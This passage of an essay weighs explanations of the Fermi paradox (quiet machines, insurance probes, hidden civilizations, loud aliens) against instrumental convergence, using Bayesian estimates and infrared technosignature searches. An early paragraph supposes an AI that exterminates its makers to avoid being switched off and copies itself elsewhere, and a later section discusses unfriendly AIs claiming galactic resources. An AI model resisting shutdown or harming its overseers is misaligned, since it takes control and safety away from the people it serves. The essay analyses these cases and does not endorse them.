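Such changes may be avoidable, however. A machine can learn about local conditions without changing what it wants, and it can check copied instructions much more strictly than a cell can. Suppose filling the Galaxy takes 250 billion copies, one for each star, and one copy in a thousand has an error in its goals. Without checks, there would be 250 million such errors. If each check independently misses one error in a thousand, three checks reduce the expected number to 0.25 and four to 0.00025. But the checks may not be independent, since a flaw in the checking system, or a rival that tampered with it, could defeat them all at once.

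Rees and Livio's explanation fails whether or not a machine civilization's copies of itself change. If they change, selection favours those that spread. If they don't, the first machine's goals spread through the Galaxy intact. The lack of natural selection matters only until a civilization starts copying itself, and it gives the civilization no reason not to start.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that evolving AIs would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things, and that cooperation becomes more adaptive as safety and wealth increase. Cooperation is a reason to treat neighbours well, but not to leave empty systems alone. Diminishing returns are more relevant because they work like a bounded goal. When extra resources add little, the decision to expand depends mainly on whether expansion makes a civilization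 safer.

The forum reply also raises a problem for the idea that the universe is silent because AIs destroy their makers. The machines would still be there, and it would be odd if something ruthless enough to exterminate a species had no interest in the rest of the universe. A machine might kill its makers only to stop them from switching it off, but a machine that cares so much about survival has a good reason to keep copies of itself elsewhere.

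So the machines that stay home do so because of their final goals. Neither Rees and Livio nor Popov identifies a physical obstacle or a danger that would make expansion a poor way to achieve most goals. Their machines may seek no further resources, but they are no more evidence against instrumental convergence than the contemplative people of Vega were.

### Probes as insurance

Ivliev agrees with Popov that AI would end expansion for prestige, but asks why a rational AI would refuse to make interstellar backups. The argument starts from a threshold Ivliev calls "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", which a civilization reaches when its machines can run, repair and extend an industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from this threshold.

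Before the threshold, every interstellar mission is a major undertaking. After it, machines design, build and repair the probes, so sending one more takes little extra effort. A probe needs no life support, can lie dormant for thousands of years, and is no great loss if it fails and there are many others. It could carry scientific archives, genomes or even embryos. It could also be sent to study living planets in more detail than telescopes allow.

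Ivliev's example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is

½*mv*² = ½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10⁶ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ J

Humanity uses that much energy in a little over two seconds. This leaves out braking and the energy that goes into the exhaust. With an engine whose exhaust moves at 3 percent of the speed of light, the probe would need nearly its own weight in propellant to speed up and stop. Accelerating that propellant would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 19 seconds of humanity's energy use.

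About 10,000 stars lie within 100 light-years, so launching one probe a year would cover them all in 10,000 years. If each successful probe builds two or three more from local materials, Ivliev expects between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. Probes would fill the reachable region in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. That figure is the time needed to cross the Galaxy's disc at 1 percent of the speed of light, and it excludes stops to build new probes. Even if the stops took ten times as long as the flights, the total would be only 110 million years.

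Ivliev reduces the decision to a comparison of expected values. Sending probes is rational if

*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilization living in one place, *V* is the value it places on its survival and knowledge, and *c* is what the probes cost. A launch every year would take less than a millionth of humanity's present energy use, so *c* is tiny. Ivliev concludes that a civilization would refuse only if it faced no danger or placed no value on the long term.

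The formula leaves out two things. The backups may not work, and the probes may be dangerous. Let *q* be the chance that a backup saves what the civilization values, and *r* the risk that the probes cause an equally bad disaster. If *c* is now a share of *V*, the condition becomes

*qp* > *r* + *c*

If *p* is 10 percent and backups work half the time, sending the probes is worthwhile only if *r* is below about 5 percent, however little energy they use. Ivliev expects civilizations to limit copying, inspect the probes regularly and keep the power to shut them down. These precautions would help, but an order to stop could take up to 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy.

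A civilization whose values made *q* zero would also decline to expand. A mind that cares only about its own uninterrupted contemplation gains nothing from a copy that wakes up near another star after the original dies. Rees and Livio's argument requires nearly all machines to have such goals.

Ivliev's case for backups is persuasive for most other goals. It also counts against several other explanations of the silence. A civilization that computes at home, heads for a black hole or sleeps until the universe is colder could still send out a few backups. Ivliev says such a civilization would spend most, but not necessarily all, of its resources at home.

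Ivliev proposes that no old civilization within reach has passed the threshold, perhaps because the transition is too dangerous. If one had, Ivliev would expect to find at least a few of its probes in or near the Solar System. Ivliev uses quiet probes only to describe how a successful civilization would probably spread, not to explain how the Galaxy could be full of civilizations.

Insurance explains why a civilization would spread, but not why it would leave the energy of the stars it reaches unused. A machine that can turn an asteroid into two more probes can also build solar collectors, and use the first few to power construction of the rest. Ivliev suggests that advanced machines may want to avoid waste heat, interference with living worlds, and detection. Concern for living worlds would protect only some systems, but the risk of detection could be a reason for restraint everywhere if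 there is anyone dangerous who might detect them.

### Rulers who leave the stars alone

Another online essay imagines civilizations that take control of vast regions without visibly changing them. They allow life to evolve there and intervene only to stop young civilizations from becoming rivals. They resemble the guards left by a dormant civilization, except that their makers are awake. (Robin Hanson's well-known model of "loud" aliens assumes that expanding civilizations make obvious changes to their territory.)

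The essay suggests several motives. A civilization with little going on in most of its territory may find it easier to stay united. It may want to study young civilizations without influencing them, or to hide from possible enemies. Several powers may also have agreed to stay quiet to avoid a war, much as states don't seize international waters because a larger coalition would resist. There may be other motives we can't imagine.

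We can't rule out unimaginable motives, but they could explain almost any behaviour. The comparison with international waters is weaker than it seems, because fishing fleets exploit the high seas heavily even though no state owns them. An agreement not to conquer the stars would not stop anyone from using them. The desire to stay united is a more promising explanation, since agents with almost any goal want their distant parts to keep working for them. But that desire favours having few independent minds, and simple machines could still collect starlight.

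Another objection is that every faction would have to agree to stay silent, because a single one that broke the rule could make changes visible across the universe. The essay replies that an advanced civilization may be very good at staying stable, that the reasons for silence may convince every faction, and that a large majority could pursue any rebels. Other civilizations would not have to agree either, because if the first to expand was a quiet one, it could impose its rule on a region a billion light-years across.

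Pursuit is difficult because a fugitive that travels as fast as its pursuers keeps its head start. Warning would also be short. If rebels set out at 99 percent of the speed of light, an outpost 1,000 light-years away would see them leave only about ten years before they arrived. To enforce silence reliably, the rulers would need forces almost everywhere before a rebellion began. They could therefore solve the non-exclusivity problem only by expanding as thoroughly as any empire.

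One reader of the essay objected that quiet civilizations might expand more slowly and lose territory to less careful ones. Capturing most of a star's energy would be visible, so they would have less energy for fast travel. This disadvantage may be small. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-braked replicators at 80 percent of the speed of light takes about 9 × 10²⁰ joules, which humanity uses in a year and a half. A civilization could therefore send fast probes to other galaxies without using more power than we do, though it could not launch a billion of them in six hours.

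### Hiding from attack

Fear is probably the best general reason for secrecy, because a civilization has to survive to achieve almost anything. Lane derives a strategy from two convergent goals, self-preservation and acquiring resources. Self-preservation leads to concealment, for reasons Lane takes partly from the novelist Liu Cixin, who compares the universe to a dark forest where every civilization is an armed hunter. A hunter that notices another has to shoot first, because it can't know whether the other is dangerous.

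On Earth, rivals can learn to cooperate by rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad, but this fails if neither side can interpret what the other does. Learning to cooperate also takes repeated communication, which could give away a civilization's location. A weak civilization may also become stronger. Signals that left Earth in the 2020s will reach a listener 100 light-years away in the 2120s, and nothing the listener sends in response can get here before the 2220s. By then humanity might be far more dangerous, especially with advanced AI. Even a harmless neighbour could broadcast the listener's position to somebody stronger.

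Lane argues that no civilization can be sure it has no stronger neighbours. Even a civilization alone in its galaxy could keep fearing them, because an empty galaxy would look the same as one full of hidden, hostile civilizations.

However, a civilization can't start hiding early enough to conceal every sign of life on its planet. The Earth's atmosphere has contained signs of life for about two billion years, and a hunter with good telescopes could have found them long before anyone built a radio. If hunters destroyed every living world they found, we would probably not be here. Lane answers that hunters would want to study living planets before destroying them.

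This follows from Lane's unusual interpretation of the second goal. Lane argues that a civilization would not need materials from other stars, because transporting them would take more resources than recycling or mining them at home. Information is the resource worth collecting, and it is much easier to send. Every living planet has a different history, so even primitive ones could offer new information. Hooked burdock seeds, for example, inspired Velcro, and a civilization from a planet without such seeds might never have thought of it.

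In Lane's example, a civilization near the centre of the Galaxy sends out 50 probes, each of which builds ten more. Lane expects three rounds of copying to spread the probes across the whole disc, each watching a sphere 100 light-years in radius. At an average of 1 percent of the speed of light, this takes about five million years. The arithmetic is slightly off, because three rounds produce 50,000 probes, enough to cover only about a fifth of the disc even in a single layer. Five rounds would produce five million, more than enough. The probes send smaller ones to study promising planets in secret. If the inhabitants become too dangerous, the probes destroy them.

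Lane expects no widespread colonization, because 100 settled planets are 100 times as easy to notice as one, and finding any of them could lead an enemy to the others. The strength of this argument depends on whether the settlements can be traced from one another. In the table's hypothetical case, an enemy has a 1 percent chance of finding each settlement and destroys every one it finds.

| Settlements | Chance of losing all, if the enemy must find each one separately | Chance of losing all, if finding one reveals the rest |
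|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10% |
| 100 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 63% |

Human spies work in separate cells so that a captured agent can't betray everyone. A civilization could do the same by founding settlements that don't know each other's locations. This would be hard to do perfectly, since an enemy might trace a probe's path or find all the settlements by the same method. But if it worked even partly, fear of attack would favour many hidden settlements over a single hidden home.

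Lane's argument about transport also applies only to civilizations that want to bring materials home. A civilization that wants to create happy minds can run them near any star, and a machine whose goal is to calculate more digits of pi can do so there and send back only the results. Agents with goals like these can use distant matter where it is, so they would need another reason to leave it alone, such as the risk that using it would attract attention.

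### How much an unseen civilization could use

A civilization could use a lot of energy in total and still stay unseen. If it took a millionth of the light of each of the Galaxy's 250 billion stars, it would have as much power as 250,000 Suns, on the generous assumption that every star is as bright as the Sun. No star would dim noticeably, since the Sun's own output varies by about a thousandth over its 11-year cycle. A complete Dyson swarm around one star would be much easier to detect and would supply only 1/250,000 as much power.

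A civilization could also control far more resources than it used, as a dormant one would if it posted guards. The civilizations in these accounts still seek security, information or territory, so their invisibility is not evidence against instrumental convergence.

Fear of attack also comes from a civilization's situation rather than its tastes, so it could affect agents with many different goals. But it gives them a reason to avoid visible activity, not expansion as such. It would explain why we don't see rebuilt stars if nearly every civilization considers the danger greater than the benefit. A civilization with an unbounded goal might take the risk, because it gives up a great deal by leaving almost all starlight unused. Lane replies that a single hunter could make the Galaxy dangerous for everyone, whether or not they believed in the danger. That is true only if the hunter can find and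 stop a fast-growing civilization in time, which again requires probes nearly everywhere.

### What a search could find

Rees and Livio's contemplative machines would leave little for astronomers to find. Rees and Livio suggest looking for Dyson spheres and alien artefacts, which could show that machine civilizations exist, but their account doesn't predict that either should be common. Popov's explanation has the same problem.

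Ivliev suggests that small, inactive probes could survive for a very long time on the Moon, on asteroids or in stable orbits, and that future telescopes might notice odd lights or patterns of dust around nearby planets. Finding an old probe would show that a civilization had expanded without visibly changing the Galaxy. Finding none after thorough searches would support Ivliev's view that no such civilization arose within reach.

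Those searches have hardly begun. Centauri Dreams describes AI models that have identified debris from human missions in images taken by the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, a spacecraft that maps the Moon. The same models might find objects that people did not leave there, but much of the Solar System has not been explored in this much detail. Ivliev treats the absence of artefacts as informative but admits that a small one could be very hard to detect. For now, that difficulty seems more important than what he infers from the absence.

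Deliberate concealment makes searches even less informative, because the hypothesis predicts that they will find nothing. Lane nevertheless proposes a test using reports of unidentified objects in the sky. In Lane's example, a report has a 5 percent chance of being a mistake or hoax, and the assumed chance of such a report if aliens are here is 50 percent. Someone who initially saw a 1 percent chance of aliens on or near Earth should then raise it to 9 percent, while someone who started at 10 percent should raise it to 53 percent. This calculation treats the chance that a given report is false as the chance of getting such a report if there are no aliens, which is a different quantity. Because the result depends heavily on the starting estimate, Lane proposes comparing reports with one another instead.

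Lane predicts that secretive visitors would avoid cities, rarely return to the same place, and sometimes be caught by surprise. To test this, investigators would rank reports by how reliable they are and how hard to explain in ordinary terms. If the highest-ranked reports matched the predicted behaviour more often than chance, Lane would count this in favour of the hypothesis. But brief, unrepeated sightings in remote places are also the hardest to investigate, so they would tend to remain unexplained even if there were no visitors. A useful test would have to compare sightings that investigators had an equally good chance of explaining.

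## How much an empty sky can tell us about goals

Astronomers have seen no expanding civilizations in the parts of the sky they have examined, and only this observation is evidence about what capable agents want. The hypotheses that civilizations are sleeping (aestivation), shrinking (transcension) or hiding are attempts to explain it. Nobody has observed such a civilization, and ten more hypotheses of this kind would not make instrumental convergence any less likely. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) complain in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that people entertain these hypotheses only because they would explain the silence.

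### The probability of silence

Suppose there have been *N* mature civilizations that we could have seen if they had visibly expanded, and each visibly expands with probability *f*, whatever the others do. The probability that we see nothing is

(1 − *f*)^*N*

If *N* is zero, this probability is 1 for any value of *f*, so we can't infer anything about goals from the silence. If *N* is 1,000 and *f* is a half, the probability is about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

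A civilization counts towards *f* only if it can expand, chooses to, and does so in a way we can see. Suppose 90 percent of civilizations can expand, 90 percent of those do, and one in a thousand of the expanders visibly alters its stars. Then *f* is about 0.0008, even though 81 percent of civilizations expand, as instrumental convergence predicts.

Now take someone who finds instrumental convergence persuasive and gives an 80 percent chance to *f* = 0.5 and a 20 percent chance to *f* = 0.0001. This person also knows that *N* is either 0 or 1,000 and thinks the two equally likely. Bayes' rule says to multiply the initial chance of each value of *f* by the probability of silence if that value is correct:

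*f* = 0.5: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.400

*f* = 0.0001: 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.190

The chance that *f* is 0.5 is now 0.400 out of 0.590, or 68 percent. The table gives the results for other opinions about *N*.

| Chance that *N* = 1,000, before looking | Chance that *f* = 0.5, after seeing nothing | Chance that *N* = 1,000, after seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 0.9% |
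| 50% | 68% | 15% |
| 95% | 18% | 77% |

The same silent sky hardly changes the opinion about *f* in the top row but overturns it in the bottom row. In both cases, the observer learns that civilizations are probably not both numerous and inclined to expand visibly. An observer who was sure that other civilizations exist stops believing that they expand, while one who doubted that they exist concludes that there are none.

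### One exception among many

The formula also explains the non-exclusivity problem. Suppose each civilization has a 99 percent chance of staying out of sight. With ten civilizations, the chance that all of them remain hidden is 90 percent. With 1,000, it is about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance that all 1,000 stay out of sight, each can have at most about a 1 in 1,400 chance of expanding visibly. Sandberg and colleagues likewise argue that self-destruction would do little to resolve the paradox if it eliminated only 99 percent of civilizations.

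David Brin called this difficulty the "Exclusion Principle" in 1983, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). The difficulty grows if civilizations can cross between galaxies, because *N* then includes every civilization within reach. In Kipping's model, if expansions start just often enough to have filled half the universe by now, a slightly higher rate would have filled 99.9 percent of it.

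All this assumes that civilizations make their choices independently. If one cause could keep all of them out of sight, and the chance that it exists is *s*, the probability of silence becomes

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)^*N*

where *f* is now the chance that a civilization would visibly expand without that cause. However large *N* is, the result can't fall below *s*. Sandberg and colleagues use the same reasoning for failures of detection. If each observation can fail separately, enough observations make up for the failures. If all of them share one flaw, more observations don't help.

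Even a small chance of a shared cause makes silence much weaker evidence about *f*. Suppose we know that 1,000 civilizations exist and initially think there is an 80 percent chance that *f* is 0.5. Without a shared cause, silence reduces that chance to practically nothing. If there is a 10 percent chance of a shared cause, silence reduces it only to 30 percent.

A danger common to all civilizations could be such a cause. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that natural selection on a cosmic scale may eliminate species that advertise themselves, leaving only discreet ones. Fear alone is a weaker explanation than actual predators, because each species could judge the risk differently.

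Enforcement makes silence more likely by reducing the number of independent choices. Suppose 1,000 civilizations live in territories controlled by five old powers, each of which either expands visibly or keeps everyone in its territory quiet. If *f* is a half, the chance of silence is 1 in 32, or 1 in 2 if a single power rules them all. But we would then learn from the silence about the preferences of only five rulers, or one, and almost nothing about the other civilizations.

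### How many civilizations there might have been

Estimates of the number of civilizations usually start from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilization stays detectable. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes largely from using a single best guess for each factor.

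"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example with nine factors that are multiplied together to get the chance of a civilization arising around a star. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying their averages of 0.1 gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, and the chance that such a galaxy is empty would be 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

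The real uncertainties are far larger. Sandberg and colleagues model the rate at which life begins on a suitable planet using a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They then estimate how likely we are to be alone, before and after accounting for various observations.

| Observation taken into account | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
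|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last two rows depend on assumptions about how civilizations behave. For the row about starlight, Sandberg and colleagues assume even odds that galaxy-wide civilizations are possible and a 1 percent chance that any given civilization becomes one. For the last row, they use a model in which civilizations spread and settle permanently. Because that model already assumes expansion, we can't use the resulting 99.6 percent as an independent estimate of *N* to work out what civilizations want.

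In their analysis, the silence should mostly make us revise the factor we knew least about, the share of suitable planets where life begins. The median estimate for that share falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of civilizations falls by at most about half. If this is right, silence is mainly evidence that life is rare and only weak evidence about how civilizations behave.

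However, Sandberg and colleagues assume that at least one civilization in a hundred is detectable, which rules out near-universal restraint. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if this fraction were radically uncertain. I think their assumption is reasonable if civilizations choose independently, since we know of no preference that nearly all of them would share. It is less secure if restraint could have a shared cause or be enforced.

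### What astronomers would have seen

The largest searches look for waste heat from civilizations that use much of a galaxy's starlight. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies observed by the space telescope WISE. They found none in which a civilization was turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into infrared radiation. Only 50 galaxies were bright enough in the infrared for a civilization to be converting more than 50 percent, and dust warmed by young stars can also make a galaxy that bright.

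A hundred thousand galaxies may contain more or fewer than a hundred thousand civilizations. If *N* is fairly large and none of *N* civilizations has expanded visibly, we can be 95 percent confident that *f* is below about 3/*N*. The table shows how this limit depends on how common mature civilizations are, assuming astronomers would have noticed every visible expansion.

| Mature civilizations | *N* in 100,000 galaxies | Upper limit on *f* |
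|---|---|---|
| One per galaxy | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| One per 1,000 galaxies | 100 | 3% |
| One per 10,000 galaxies | 10 | 26% |
| One per 100,000 galaxies | 1 | 95% |

The survey therefore limits the number of visible expanders per galaxy very well, but it can't separate rare civilizations from restrained ones.

Later searches have looked for smaller amounts of heat. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, treated all the longer-wavelength infrared light from 19,617 galaxies as if it might be artificial. They conclude that at most one nearby galaxy in 6,200 could contain machinery at about room temperature that uses 21 percent or more of the starlight of a galaxy like ours. They left out galaxies whose colours suggested heavy star formation or an active black hole. A galaxy containing such machinery could have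 the same colours, but they report that including the omitted galaxies barely changes the limits.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* covers only 129 galaxies but models each in detail. A swarm of collectors removes as much energy from a galaxy's visible and ultraviolet light as it adds in the infrared, so the researchers fitted stars, dust, black holes and swarms together, using measurements in 24 bands. They tested the method by adding artificial swarms to the data. In galaxies that have stopped forming stars, it could detect swarms that took as little as 4 or 5 percent of the light.

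None of the 129 galaxies showed any sign of a swarm. The researchers conclude that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies contain swarms that take a quarter of the starlight. The 3/*N* rule would give a limit of 2.3 percent if the method never missed a swarm.

*Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) finds from radio searches that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies has artificial radio emission on the scale of a whole galaxy's power. But a civilization can expand without broadcasting, so the lack of radio signals is weaker evidence about the desire for resources than the lack of a heat signal would be.

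These searches can all miss a civilization that uses only a thousandth of its galaxy's light, and they would certainly miss the kind of quiet machines Ivliev describes.

A civilization's goals may also affect how visible it is. Most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars, but small, dim stars are far more numerous and last much longer. *The Ĝ Infrared Search* describes work by Brian Lacki, who suggests that a civilization that wants its energy supply to last might enclose only the dim stars. *Slysh haloes* (2026) adds that a civilization short of building material should run its machines fairly warm, while one trying to make its energy last over cosmic time should run them much colder. The colder machines would emit much of their waste heat at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio, which the usual infrared searches don't cover. These searches are therefore more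 likely to find a civilization in a hurry than one conserving energy for the long term.

### Candidates around single stars

Astronomers have also looked for swarms around individual stars. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, searched data on about five million stars within 1,000 light-years and announced seven candidates in 2024. All are small red stars that give off more infrared light than expected, as they would if a partial swarm were absorbing 7 to 17 percent of their output.

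Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied these seven stars and three similar ones. The stars seem ordinary, and those with detailed spectra show no sign of being young, as stars with thick discs of warm dust usually are. That left the infrared light unexplained. In another paper from the project, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to look at two of the candidates. For both, the extra light came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star. A swarm at the right temperature would have been much too close to its star for the telescope to separate the two.

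The other five may have the same explanation. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that dusty galaxies with very hot centres are common enough to account for all seven candidates by chance. Zackrisson and colleagues add that older data put the infrared source slightly to one side of the star in most cases.

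A confirmed swarm around one star could tell us more about goals than the silent sky does, even though it would not be an example of interstellar expansion, because it would prove that at least one capable civilization exists. Griffith and colleagues argue that enclosing a star is much harder than travelling between stars. Humanity's solar panels fall short of covering the Sun by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while our farthest probes fall short of the nearest star by a factor of only a few thousand. A civilization with a complete swarm could therefore probably have travelled to other stars. If astronomers found many old swarms, each with no others nearby, they would have a sample of civilizations that gathered energy at home and did not spread.

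### If expanding civilizations leave no observers

Another reason *N* may be smaller than it seems is that we would not be here to look at the sky if an expanding civilization had taken over the Earth before humans evolved.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model with two kinds of civilization. "Loud" civilizations expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they control. "Quiet" ones lack at least one of these traits. The model also assumes that no independent civilization like ours arises inside a loud one's territory.

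Hanson and colleagues start by asking why humanity appeared so early. If intelligent life depends on *n* very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them within a time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting roughly 2,000 times as long, so most civilizations should arise in the distant future. Loud civilizations would explain our early date, because once they have filled the universe, no new civilization can arise in an empty region.

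The model also explains why we might not see them coming. Suppose a civilization started to expand some time ago at a steady speed. We can see it if its light has reached us, but we are here to see it only if its frontier has not. Leaving aside the expansion of the universe, the share of possible starting points within range of its light that meets both conditions is

1 − (*v*/*c*)³

where *v* is the speed of the frontier and *c* is the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the share is 87.5 percent. At 90 percent, it is 27 percent, and at 99 percent, only 3 percent. The other starting points don't count towards *N*, because a civilization that had started there would already have replaced us.

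The sky could look empty even if fast-expanding civilizations controlled much of the universe. Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. They use the silence mainly to estimate how fast these civilizations expand, and conclude that the speed must be more than half that of light, since we would probably see slower ones.

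This argument assumes that expanders prevent new observers from arising. If they leave living planets alone, as the guards of a dormant civilization might, we could be inside their territory, and an empty sky would again be evidence against visible expansion. Hanson and colleagues also allow that alien regions might look only slightly different from empty ones. In that case, the regions could be more common or expand more slowly, and astronomers might find their borders as long circular arcs across the sky.

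Suppose that quiet civilizations sometimes become loud. The model then implies that many quiet civilizations can live nearby only if this change is very rare. With six hard steps, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every loud one before we should expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active here now, the ratio must exceed ten million, if quiet civilizations last a million years on average. So if more than about one civilization in 10,000 becomes loud, our galaxy has probably never had another quiet civilization whose restraint could be evidence about goals.

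In a review with the same title as the paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Moore (2022) points out that if humanity is early, there should be many planets where life has completed only some of the steps to intelligence. Finding simple life that began independently on several worlds would rule out the idea that life almost never starts. The silence would then be better evidence about how civilizations behave, though the later steps could still be very unlikely.

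### Three ways to count observers

How much we learn also depends on how we reason from our own existence, which philosophers disagree about. For example, three possible universes might seem equally likely before we consider any evidence. In the first, only one civilization ever arises. In the second, 1,000 would arise, but the earliest expands and prevents the rest. In the third, 1,000 arise and none visibly expands.

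The simplest approach assumes we would have existed in any case. We would then expect to see the expander in the second universe, so seeing none rules that universe out.

Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist. If we count only young civilizations that have not yet expanded, they all see a silent sky in each of the three universes, so the silence is not evidence for any one universe over the others.

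The self-indication assumption gives more weight to universes with more observers in our situation. The universe with 1,000 quiet civilizations has 1,000 times as many such observers as either alternative.

| Universe | Treating our existence as given | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One civilization ever arises | 50% | 33% | 0.1% |
| The earliest of many expands and prevents the rest | 0% | 33% | 0.1% |
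| Many arise and none visibly expands | 50% | 33% | 99.8% |

These figures are based on the same observation of an empty sky. Self-indication makes widespread restraint almost certain, and Hanson and colleagues note that it favours higher ratios of quiet to loud civilizations in proportion to their size. Self-sampling gives a different answer if we also count the later inhabitants of an expanding civilization. There could be so many of them that we would be very unlikely to find ourselves among the few who lived before the expansion, which counts against the second universe.

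Centauri Dreams describes a related difficulty in Kipping's work. Our existence seems easy to explain if expansions are so rare that most of the universe remains untouched. But the rate of expansions presumably depends on how often technological species arise, so such a universe may also have very few species like ours, and self-indication counts against that. Kipping notes that there is not yet a definitive theory of anthropic reasoning.

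I would not put much weight on the 99.8 percent. Critics of self-indication object that it would let a philosopher become nearly certain that the universe is crowded without making any astronomical observations. Still, the disagreement means that nobody can say how strongly the silence counts against expansion without taking a side on how to count observers.

### Silence as evidence about friendly and unfriendly AI

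In a 2013 online discussion, one participant argued that the silence of the sky suggests "unfriendly" AIs rarely arise. A "friendly" AI here is a superintelligent system that shares its makers' values, while an "unfriendly" one pursues other goals regardless of those values. The participant reasoned that an unfriendly AI has fewer rules to follow and can therefore claim resources more easily, so we should be more surprised to see no unfriendly AIs than to see no friendly ones.

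Most of the others disagreed. A friendly AI also has good uses for the Galaxy, and a reason to expand quickly in case it meets an unfriendly one. A rule against disturbing life would hardly slow it down, because most places have no life. One participant suggested that the difference in expansion speed might be only that between 99.999 and 99.9999 percent of the speed of light, which would not change what we see in the sky. Another pointed out that an AI that is friendly to its alien makers need not be friendly to us. And if a friendly AI that did care about us were nearby, we would have to explain why it permits so much suffering on Earth.

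One participant proposed a better version of the argument. Restraint or respect for others' territory might be more common among the values of evolved creatures than among randomly chosen goals. An AI that faithfully served such creatures would then be somewhat more likely to leave the stars alone than an AI with a random goal. The participant thought this did almost nothing to explain the silence, because both kinds of AI would very probably expand.

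An example shows that both sides have a point. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that no mature AI is near enough to see, a 25 percent chance that there is one friendly AI, and a 25 percent chance that there is one unfriendly AI. Suppose also that a friendly AI expands visibly 90 percent of the time and an unfriendly one 99 percent of the time.

| Possibility | Before looking | Chance of silence | After seeing nothing |
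|---|---|---|---|
| No mature AI nearby | 50% | 100% | 94.8% |
| One friendly AI | 25% | 10% | 4.7% |
| One unfriendly AI | 25% | 1% | 0.5% |

The silence makes a friendly AI ten times as likely as an unfriendly one, although the two started out equally likely. So the original argument is valid if their chances of staying invisible differ. But nearly all the probability has shifted to neither existing, so the silence is mostly evidence against any mature AI nearby. Even this inference is weaker if expanding AIs prevent new observers from arising, because nobody would be there to observe the cases in which one expanded.

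We can learn little from this about the AI that humanity will build. To learn more, we would have to assume that alien engineers exist, face the same difficulties as ours, and succeed about as often.

### Restraint between the stars and restraint at home

Even if we had good evidence that civilizations leave other stars alone, we would learn little from it about what they do around their own. An agent that never left the Solar System could still use the Sun's whole output, 1.9 × 10¹³ times the power humanity uses now. The heat limit that Balbi and Lingam describe would not stop it, because its machines could work in space.

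Such an agent would also be hard to see from another star unless it used a large part of its sun's light. If it used 1 percent, it would have 190 billion times as much power as humanity uses, but it would produce much less extra infrared light than any of the Hephaistos candidates seemed to produce.

The amounts of energy that matter on a planet are smaller still. The waste heat that might collapse Earth's ecosystems is one part in 38 billion of the Sun's output. An agent could ruin its home planet this way without travelling to another star, and none of these searches would detect it.
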